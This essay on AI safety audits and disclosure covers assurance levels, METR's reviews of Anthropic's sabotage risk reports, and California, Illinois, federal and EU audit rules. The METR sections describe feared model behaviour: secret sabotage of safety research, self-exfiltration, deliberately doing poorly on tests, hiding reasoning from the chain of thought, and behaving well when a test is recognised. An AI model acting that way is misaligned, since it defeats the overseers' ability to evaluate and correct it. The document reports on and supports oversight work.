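Secrecy about the requirements themselves is a more serious problem. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes a federal review created by an executive order in June 2026. A group led by the National Security Agency was to design a framework under which the government sees new models for up to 30 days before release. Nobody has to publish how the group assesses the models, and the White House has said it will keep the framework secret. If a developer announced that its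 model had passed such a review, readers would not know what requirements the model had met.

De Mooy accepts that some tests should stay classified. She points to export controls, where for decades the government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, without revealing how its experts assess a product. Officials could likewise announce which AI capabilities trigger a review while keeping the test questions secret. This precedent supports keeping particular tests secret, but it doesn't justify a developer withholding its general practices or its results.

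### Why narrow audits worry the Center for Democracy and Technology

Three days before the letter came out, the Center for Democracy and Technology published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), guidelines for lawmakers by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. The paper takes third-party assessment seriously but warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully.

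O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and assessors then struggle to get the cooperation they need to change anything important. He and his co-authors want audits to examine both the technology and the incentives inside AI companies, such as whether a manager's bonus depends on releasing a model on time.

Critics also worry about who decides what an attestation covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), they warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its overseers, and note that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk, which could leave out harms to civil rights and liberties. Certificates issued under a code written around biological weapons and cyberattacks would cover only those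 risks. A civil rights lawyer could not use them to learn whether the same model treats job applicants fairly, but she might find something useful in a system card that covered more ground.

The guidelines don't show that publication would solve these problems. A company that does the minimum for an auditor can also write the shortest summary that a disclosure law allows. Bogen has said that outside testers can't change how companies behave "without a complementary suite of tools", and publication would need similar support. But readers can see when a public report is thin, while they might not be able to tell from a certificate whether the audit was minimal or demanding.

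### How much developers disclose now

The best-known measure of disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen companies scores out of 100 for what they reveal about a flagship model and how they build and distribute it. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

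Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they mitigate them. The research team concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, because the industry as a whole has little incentive either way.

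Customers may give developers some incentive to disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for "upstream" information, which covers the data, labor and computing that go into a model. Business customers can insist on answers before they sign a contract, unlike someone who downloads a chatbot. But this disclosure is at best the supplier's own account, and four companies are too few to rule out other explanations for the gap, such as IBM's unusually high score.

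The index measures how much companies disclose, and much of it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A company could gain points by describing its energy use and still say little about how it protects its weights. Some of the indicators and companies changed between editions, so the fall in the average doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. The scores also predate most of SB 53's effects, and the models they cover, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are now well out of date.

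Readers can weigh the index the way Siegel-Singh recommends weighing evaluations. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies scored. The paper states this on its first page, adds that the team had finalized the scores before he started, and names the colleague who independently reviewed his contributions. Readers who still suspect favoritism can look at how the team scored Google.

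### Objections to relying on publication

A published safety report is a company's claim about itself. Fortune pointed out that when OpenAI and Anthropic first described their break-ins, nobody independent had confirmed what happened. Defenders of disclosure can accept this, since most of them want an assessor to check the report. In OpenAI's case, an outside team did investigate within weeks, and it could examine specific claims in the company's public account. Publication also makes lying riskier. An employee, a hacked company or a later leak can contradict a false statement in a public report, and the statement can lead to a penalty under SB 53. Far fewer people who know better would hear a false statement made to a certifier in a confidential meeting.

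Developers also choose what to publish, and the low scores on the transparency index suggest that many choose to publish little. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one for certificates, because a developer can be selective with an assessor too, as OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce show. A law or a standard format could list the items that every developer must report. Readers could then see if a developer had left one out, such as the number of people with access to its weights.

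Few people read these documents, but most of the benefits don't require many readers. One security researcher can find the missing bribery test, and one journalist can tell the public about a footnote. Such scrutiny works best for broken promises, which make good news stories. A subtle statistical error in a biology test might go unnoticed for months, or forever, unless a specialist happens to look. A short statement from a good assessor would be useful to the many people who will never read a system card, and a developer could publish it alongside the full report.

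The objection that public disclosure discourages candor is harder to answer. A developer that expects critics to quote every sentence may let its lawyers remove anything awkward. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The footnote soon appeared in an unfriendly article, and OpenAI might leave such an admission out of its next announcement. Assessors face the same pressure. Mother Jones used the METR team's admissions about AI agents to argue that the team's study was incomplete, and a less scrupulous team might have left out those admissions to avoid such criticism.

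The September letter offers a partial answer. It calls for evaluators to have candid one-on-one conversations with staff and a direct line to the company's board, as well as the right to publish. An engineer could then describe a near miss in private, the board could hear about it immediately, and the public could read the evaluator's conclusion without learning the engineer's name. This protects frankness in interviews reasonably well but does less for the developer's own reports, which lawyers would still have the final say over. A legal duty to report specific results would help there, because a lawyer can soften an opinion about a test more easily than the number of times the model failed it.

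## The case for publishing most findings and attesting to the rest

Supporters of a middle position want a developer to publish most of its safety argument and let an outside assessor vouch for the parts it redacts. Suppose a developer reports that hired hackers reached its model weights in two of five attempts and that it has since closed both routes, but redacts the description of the routes. An assessor who reads the full text could confirm that the redacted passage describes two closed routes and nothing worse. If the passage also mentioned a third route that was still open, the assessor could warn readers that the redaction misled them.

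Readers learn much more from a redacted report than from a certificate. They can still object that five attempts are too few or that none involved bribery, and they rely on the assessor only for the redacted lines. Brundage and colleagues have made the general case for audits of this kind, and METR has tried a version on Anthropic's risk reports.

### Why publication alone falls short

Brundage and colleagues think developers should publish more than they do now. They treat public disclosure as the baseline for an audit, because an auditor needs substantial claims to check. If a company says only that it "thought about safety" before releasing a system, confirming the claim is nearly worthless. They also doubt that legitimate reasons for secrecy explain most of the gaps in what companies and evaluators report.

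They nevertheless expect private evidence to become more important. A developer may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use, or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards, and nobody can learn much about either by testing the public product. Criminals and governments already misuse AI, so developers hold back details such as how someone might use a model to build a biological weapon. When several models work on a problem together, the final answer reveals little about how the models reached it or how they might fail. And a more capable model might deceive its testers or deliberately do badly on a test.

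Only the danger of misuse is a reason to withhold anything. A developer could address concerns about internal systems by describing them publicly, and SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use. Complex or deceptive models would still need independent testing even if the developer published everything it knew. Much of the argument therefore supports adding an auditor, and a smaller part supports letting the auditor vouch for hidden material.

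### What an audit would cover

The proposed audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The auditor would judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still be wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might find the public chatbot well protected while employees use an experimental model with far broader permissions. The developer might relax a filter after the test, or guard its public interface carefully but leave the model's weights exposed on a research server. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation might carry it out when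 other software splits the work into harmless-looking steps.

To avoid such errors, auditors would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Unexplained chip use could point to a training run the company hadn't mentioned. Interviews could reveal that staff routinely skip a release check that looks strict on paper.

This limits what an attestation about redactions can achieve. An assessor who compares the public and private versions of a risk report can say that the redactions removed nothing important, but the comparison won't reveal the experimental model if neither version mentions it.

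### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers can use the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to see how far an auditor went and which errors or lies might remain. The table summarizes the access that Brundage and colleagues propose at each level, along with their rough cost estimates. Each level builds on the one before.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Deception it could catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
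| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal information | None, since auditors largely take the company's statements at face value | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems, samples of training logs, unredacted safety arguments, interviews across departments | Cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but not long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
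| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, any internal process, all relevant staff | Most concealment, unless someone compromises the monitoring or several parties collude | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections of buildings, several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

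AAL-1 is modest enough that some other professions wouldn't call it an audit. An auditor at this level might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, which corresponds to reasonable assurance in accounting, the auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible in January 2026, but they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

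The phrase "nothing important was redacted" would mean something different at each level. An AAL-1 auditor has mostly compared two versions of the company's own document. An AAL-2 auditor has also checked some of the hidden evidence against logs and new tests, and an AAL-3 auditor could look for facts that the company left out of both versions.

### What the public would receive

Under the proposal, the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full audit report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary with the auditor's attestation that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions.

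The full report would state the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The auditor would also report any access the company had refused. Brundage and colleagues want the reasoning to be good enough for another auditor with the same access to reach similar conclusions. But they would guarantee outsiders only a standardized summary of the scope, level and conclusions, which isn't much more than a SOC 3 report. A developer could publish that summary and very little else. The middle position therefore depends on the developer also publishing its own detailed argument, which an audit alone wouldn't require.

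Miles Brundage co-founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote such audits. He explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it will run pilot projects but doesn't aim to become the auditor itself. One of its tools, BenchRisk, rates the quality of tests used to evaluate AI. An auditor could apply it to a developer's private tests and publish a judgment of their quality without revealing the questions. AVERI's donors include Fathom and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, both of which have an interest in more auditing, though no donor provides most of its money. Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies have offered it credit to use their models.

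### METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined this as the risk that a model would act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model secretly doing poor work on safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. It concluded that the risk was very low, arguing that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't dependably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

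METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what the assessors saw. Anthropic gave them an unredacted draft on August 20 and, soon after, a draft critique by one of its internal teams. They also received sample data from earlier tests of the model's behavior and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. They could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. They published the review on October 28, when both models were already in use.

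The assessors judged the redactions on four criteria: their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any hidden passages were relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of some internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that Anthropic hadn't silently cut other passages. The assessors accepted that the hidden details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and thought publishing them would have brought little benefit or done harm.

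Some of the hidden material did affect METR's verdict. It included Anthropic's estimate of how much the effective computing power used in training had increased from an earlier model to Opus 4, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public report stated that Anthropic had shared this information with the assessors. But METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimates, so readers who relied on its verdict were also relying on Anthropic's figures.

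METR agreed that the risk was very low but raised three significant objections to the argument and nine minor ones. Anthropic had treated the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as a place where bad intentions would probably show. METR thought the model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, or might recognize a safety test and behave well for that reason, in either case without writing it down. Finally, Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of future models, would be too complicated for Opus 4. Anyone can now read these objections beside Anthropic's argument and judge both.

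An earlier draft of the review listed six significant objections and seventeen minor ones. Anthropic revised its report in response, which presumably improved it, but readers of the final documents can't see most of the original problems.

### The assurance checklist

Early in the review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions on which its judgment would depend and asked the company to confirm or reject each one, with a brief explanation. It had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. It asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

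- nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability under test;
- the model had no surprising features that METR didn't know about and that would substantially affect those capabilities;
- nobody had trained the model's chain of thought to look harmless;
- nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly on tests at any point in training;
- Anthropic hadn't held back anything else that researchers would consider essential.

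If a developer penalizes a model for writing bad reasoning in its chain of thought, the model might learn to stop writing it down rather than to stop reasoning badly. When asked about this, Anthropic first said there had been negligible pressure of this kind. The assessors asked for details, and Anthropic investigated further and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report and later published information on the subject in another model's system card.

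This is good evidence that an assessor can improve a public report by asking private questions. An outside critic might have suspected the problem but couldn't have made Anthropic look into it. But the correction came from Anthropic. If the company had known about the pressure and wanted to hide it, it could have repeated its first answer, and METR might never have found out.

To help catch false answers, METR asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to employees, who might notice mistakes, and to allow interviews with staff who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic let METR contact volunteers and other employees privately. By publication METR had managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is far too few to rule out a false answer about something that only a small team would know.

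METR published the questions but not Anthropic's answers, which is a loss for readers. They know which assumptions the review depended on but, with few exceptions, not which ones Anthropic confirmed. An answer such as "we never saw the model fail tests deliberately" seems unlikely to help a thief or a competitor, and METR didn't explain why it couldn't publish the answers.

Anthropic could also read the review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, but it made no changes. The assessors had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information and leave their conclusions alone. Assessors and developers were still arguing over such terms in the autumn of 2026.

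### METR's reviews in 2026

METR (2026) applied the same four criteria to redactions in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The assessors again had the unredacted text, but this time they published two reviews, one of the version dated February 11 and one of a revised version received on March 3. Each has an appendix on the differences between the two reviews, so readers can see more of what changed than they could in 2025. When the reviews came out on March 12, Anthropic hadn't yet published the revised report. METR expected the public version to match in content and promised another review if any change materially affected its opinion.

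METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey on how people used the model. In its original review, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It thought that the survey had too few participants, that its answer options were too coarse, and that the framing of the questions made the results less reliable. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate AI research, and so add to the danger, before fully automating it.

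METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* repeats that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. METR recommends reading the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

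A pass-or-fail certificate would have hidden the most useful part of this verdict from the public, which is that the evidence was weak. A certifier could have passed Anthropic's conclusion because it was probably right, and the next developer could then have relied on a similar survey for a model that was dangerous. METR warns against that in its review and gives reasons that Anthropic or anyone else can dispute.

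METR used non-public materials in this review too, including some from an earlier one. Reusing materials saves time and lets assessors build up knowledge of a company, but outsiders may find it harder to trace which evidence supports which conclusion.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concerns the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes, has a much shorter attestation about hidden material. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nothing the four companies redacted mattered to its conclusions. One sentence is enough because a detailed report accompanies it. But the sentence covers only METR's conclusions, so a reader with a different concern, such as how well a company protects its model weights, might find something important in the same redactions.

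### Late reviews and missing invitations

A review that appears after a model's release can't stop the release. METR's assessment of the Opus 4.6 research-and-development argument relied partly on the lack of reported harm since people began using the model, and no assessor could have had that evidence beforehand. If the model had been dangerous, this kind of evidence would have shown it only after harm had occurred.

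Defenders can reply that a late review still helps with the next model, provided that model is similar. In 2025, for example, METR agreed that Anthropic's low-risk conclusion also held for other models within the report's stated limits, which gave the company a partly checked argument for similar ones. Brundage and colleagues have a better answer, which is to reassess slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, hold extra reviews around training runs and releases, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. An assessor who already knew the company's governance would have less to learn in the weeks before a release.

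Anthropic also chose to invite METR, and a developer with something to hide can choose not to invite anybody. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), the Trust hadn't done so. There may be an innocent explanation, but nobody outside the company could insist on a review.

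An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's record is somewhat reassuring because it criticized Anthropic in October 2025 and was reviewing the company's reports again a few months later. But one assessor's experience with one developer doesn't tell us much about companies less willing to hear criticism. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defense, and they think a broader legal requirement might follow. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. Readers can make a similar assumption when a developer publishes a risk report with no outside review.

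### Trusting the assessor on the hidden part

However good the review, readers have to take the assessor's word about the passages they can't see. Assessors can be careless or biased, or make honest mistakes about what matters. Even the assurance rating of METR's pilot review comes partly from insiders, since three METR employees contributed to the paper in which Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits.

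The best reply is that readers can test the assessor's judgment on the published material. If METR's criticisms of the published argument are sensible, readers have some reason to believe what it says about the rest. An assessor that only ever issued passes would give them no criticisms to judge. The test is imperfect because an assessor can reason well about a published argument and still miss a lie in a confidential document.

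A second assessor with the same access could check the first, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to be reproducible partly for this reason. They also describe zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a mathematical statement about private data without revealing the data. Members of the public could check these proofs themselves, which might one day remove the need to trust anyone. Researchers are developing such proofs for properties like privacy and fairness, but the methods still take too much computing to be practical at scale. They also work only for claims that someone can state precisely in advance. A company might eventually prove that it trained a model on approved data, but it couldn't prove this way that a redaction reasonably balances its own interests against the public's.

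Assessors will probably be more careful if someone else may later read the documents they reviewed. If an investigator read one of the unredacted documents that California's SB 53 requires developers to keep, and found that an assessor had failed to mention a way to reach the model's weights, the assessor's reputation might not recover. That threat is weak unless someone has both the right and a reason to read the documents. A government agency is the most obvious candidate.

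## Certifying bodies in law, and the case for giving government the full findings

A government agency could check an assessor's work without exposing a developer's secrets to thieves or competitors, because officials can read documents that the public can't. American laws on AI audits have made little use of this so far. California's two new laws leave an auditor's findings with the company that paid for them, and Illinois officials will receive only the same redacted report as the public. In November 2026, California's government proposed that regulators see the full findings.

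These laws also differ in who writes the code, who approves the assessor, who chooses and pays the assessor, what the assessor may inspect, what becomes public, and what legal effect a favorable finding has. A law can provide for officially approved certifiers but leave hiring one optional. It can also require an audit without specifying who is qualified to do it.

### SB 813: California's voluntary verifiers

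Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law lets California's Government Operations Agency designate auditors as independent verification organizations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show their competence and describe the tests they would use. The agency must consider their expertise in assessing AI risks, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example if an organization lied in its application or had lax cybersecurity.

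The agency approves the certifiers, but the law doesn't require it to write a code for AI developers. According to *SB 813*, a July 2026 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have given that job to a seven-member commission. The commission would have written minimum standards for checking whether a system met California law and advanced standards for identifying systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have specialized in the advanced standards. The final law includes neither the commission nor the standards. Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies, so two IVOs could examine the same developer quite differently.

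Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Those that do choose the IVO themselves and pay it reasonable market rates, on terms that don't depend on the result. The law gives the IVO no right to inspect anything, so it can inspect only what the developer agrees to.

Each year, an IVO must send the agency and the Legislature summaries of its standards and methods, and report any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It can redact these documents on much the same grounds as a developer can under SB 53. The reports could help people judge an IVO, but they need not include any findings about developers, and no other part of the law requires anyone to publish such findings. If an IVO discovered that hired hackers could reach a developer's model weights, SB 813 would not stop the developer from keeping that secret.

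### What an audit is worth in court

Early drafts of SB 813 gave certified developers much stronger protection from lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, similar to the affirmative defense that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had proposed. With an affirmative defense, a company can defeat a claim even if the injured person proves everything normally required to win. Suppose criminals copied a developer's weights and used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient's family might show that employees had routinely ignored the rule requiring two approvals for each copy, and still lose because the developer held a certificate.

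That protection was gone from the bill by June 2026. In July, the Assembly committee added a weaker clause, which remains in the law. Under that clause, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so a court can consider the audit and the family can still win.

The clause covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the result. A developer could cite a clean audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the family could presumably cite a bad one as evidence that the developer knew about the problem. Lawyers might therefore advise a developer to keep the audit narrow or avoid one. A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the clause's exact meaning is unclear.

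Some of the uncertainty comes from late changes to the bill. The committee wrote the clause when the commission was still going to publish standards for AI systems. The final law refers instead to standards "identified under this chapter", but the only standards it tells the agency to identify are existing ones that might help it set criteria for IVOs. A court may have to decide whether an audit under one of those standards counts.

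### AB 1405: a registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It applies to anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with California law on AI. An audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably qualify, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might not, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls.

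These auditors will have to register with the Government Operations Agency. They must list their certifications, describe their services in no more than 500 words, and submit a standard procedure that refers to any auditing standards they use. They don't have to pass an exam, and the agency must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry for it. Registration is a much weaker form of approval than an IVO designation, but it is mandatory.

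AB 1405 sets out what an auditor must tell the company. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the report must include:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with enough documentation to support them;
- measures that would fix any deficiencies, where appropriate;
- whether the company followed its own safety protocols, so far as they fall within the scope;
- the limitations of the audit, including gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had;
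- a signed and dated statement that the auditor conducted the audit as the law requires.

Outsiders would find this report useful, particularly the part about missing access. But the auditor gives it to the company, AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish any of it, and the state doesn't automatically receive a copy. The auditor must keep the report for ten years, and the agency can obtain information from it when investigating a complaint about the auditor.

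The signed statement is easy to misread because it concerns the auditor's conduct, not the developer's. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer made half the copies of its weights without the two approvals its own rule requires. The auditor would describe this in the results and would still truthfully sign the statement, because the audit followed the law. If the developer published only the signed last page, many readers would think it had passed.

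AB 1405 makes compliance easier for licensed accountants by treating them as having met its requirements for reports if they cover the required subjects and follow their profession's rules, including the AICPA's attestation standards. Those standards allow both thorough examinations and lighter reviews, and the law doesn't specify how much assurance an auditor must obtain.

### When California's rules begin

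Accounts of the timetable conflict because Governor Newsom moved several deadlines soon after he signed the laws. SB 813 gave the agency until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gave it until January 1, 2029, to open the registry. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by May 1, 2027, and to open the registry by December 1, 2027. The summary on Mondaq gives both 2027 dates for the registry, but the May date applies only to the IVO criteria.

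The order doesn't change the section of AB 1405 that prohibits unregistered people from offering or conducting covered audits starting January 1, 2029. For about thirteen months before then, developers will therefore be able to choose between registered and unregistered auditors.

### Illinois: compulsory audits and a public report

Illinois has gone further than California. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028. These duties apply to developers above SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds.

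Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer partly sets the standard for its own audit. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which requires the developer to publish a framework covering certain subjects and then to follow it. An auditor can test a promise to require two approvals for every copy of the weights much more thoroughly than a promise to take "suitable precautions". The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor needn't check whether the developer reported its incidents on time.

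Nobody licenses the auditors, but the law requires them to have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. In The Korea Times, the Malackowskis complain that no such profession exists. They think accounting firms can hire technical experts but will struggle to fit that expertise into their auditing methods, while specialist evaluators often have research relationships with the developers. They say the law forbids those relationships, but it forbids only a financial interest in the other party, so an unpaid research collaboration might be acceptable. The Malackowskis are right that Illinois can't discipline a bad auditor in any way comparable to removing it from a registry, though as founders of an AI assurance company they would benefit from the new profession they call for.

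The developer chooses and pays the auditor every year, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor has the right to see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the premises, and may restrict its notes or forbid it to copy documents. These precautions make leaks less likely, but an auditor without notes might struggle to defend a finding if the developer disputed it.

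Illinois requires the developer to publish a high-level summary of the audit's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material failures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Readers would learn considerably more from this than from a certificate. In the example of the ignored approval rule, they should find out that half the copies lacked a second approval, unless the developer can justify redacting that fact.

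The developer makes those redactions, though, and doesn't need the auditor's approval. The rules on redactions are the same as in SB 53. Because these rules are in the section of the law that the auditor checks compliance with, the auditor should be able to question redactions in the developer's framework and other published documents. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished its work, so it might be that nobody outside the company checks those redactions until the following year's audit.

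State officials are in much the same position as the public. The developer sends the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Both can request access to the audit report, but the developer can apply the same redactions. The law gives officials no routine right to the unredacted audit report. It does exempt unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

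Under the audit provisions, a favorable audit does not protect the developer from lawsuits. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how well they follow their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that described a critical audit as clean could therefore be breaking the law.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

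Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill was referred to two House committees the same day, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no progress after that. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the bill as a single national standard that would cover the largest developers and leave startups alone.

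According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, independent auditors would check each year whether "large" developers follow their own frameworks, roughly as in Illinois. Licensed IVOs would assess whether the frameworks of "very large" developers adequately limit catastrophic risk. An IVO could therefore criticize a developer that fully followed its framework, if the framework was too weak.

PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the thresholds for a very large developer at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Such a developer would have to use a licensed IVO at least every six months and give it timely access to unredacted materials. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a federal Under Secretary would license and oversee the IVOs. The government could revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or made a material misrepresentation.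 Penalties for breaking the rules on disclosure and incident reports could reach $1 million per violation per day.

Developers would publish their frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions. A discussion draft the sponsors released in June would have made less of the assessors' findings public. A federal center would have received the findings, referred problems to the Attorney General and periodically published aggregate results. Readers might have learned that two of five developers protected their model weights poorly, but the center would not have named those developers.

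### Europe's code and the White House Accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives the regulator more of the evidence. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the European Commission. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models.

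Developers that sign up to this chapter give their unredacted safety framework to the Commission's AI Office. By the time they release a model, they must also submit a report on its risks, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. The developer chooses the evaluators, and nobody licenses them. The public is entitled only to summaries of the framework and the report, and only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but doesn't prove it.

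The White House has chosen a looser arrangement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord under which the companies would "self-police", as the Associated Press put it. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, although doing so would be embarrassing.

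The table compares the other five designs. It leaves out the accord because a company can ignore it without legal consequences.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act bill | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | Each IVO proposes its methods | Legislators and existing standards bodies | Legislators, and the developer through its framework | Congress sets the aim, developers write frameworks | Experts convened by the Commission |
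| Who approves the assessor | State agency | State agency registers it without endorsing it | Nobody | Federal Under Secretary licenses IVOs | Nobody |
| Who chooses and pays | Developer, if it wants an audit | Company, if it wants or needs an audit | Developer, every year | Developer, at least every six months if very large | Developer, with some exceptions |
| What the assessor may inspect | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the company allows, but the auditor must report gaps | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Unredacted materials | Enough of the model to test it |
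| Findings the public must receive | None | None | Summary and redacted audit report | Aggregate results, in the June draft | Summaries, where necessary |
| What the government receives | IVO's yearly report on its methods | Auditor's registration details | Redacted audit report | Assessors' findings, in the June draft | Unredacted framework and model report |
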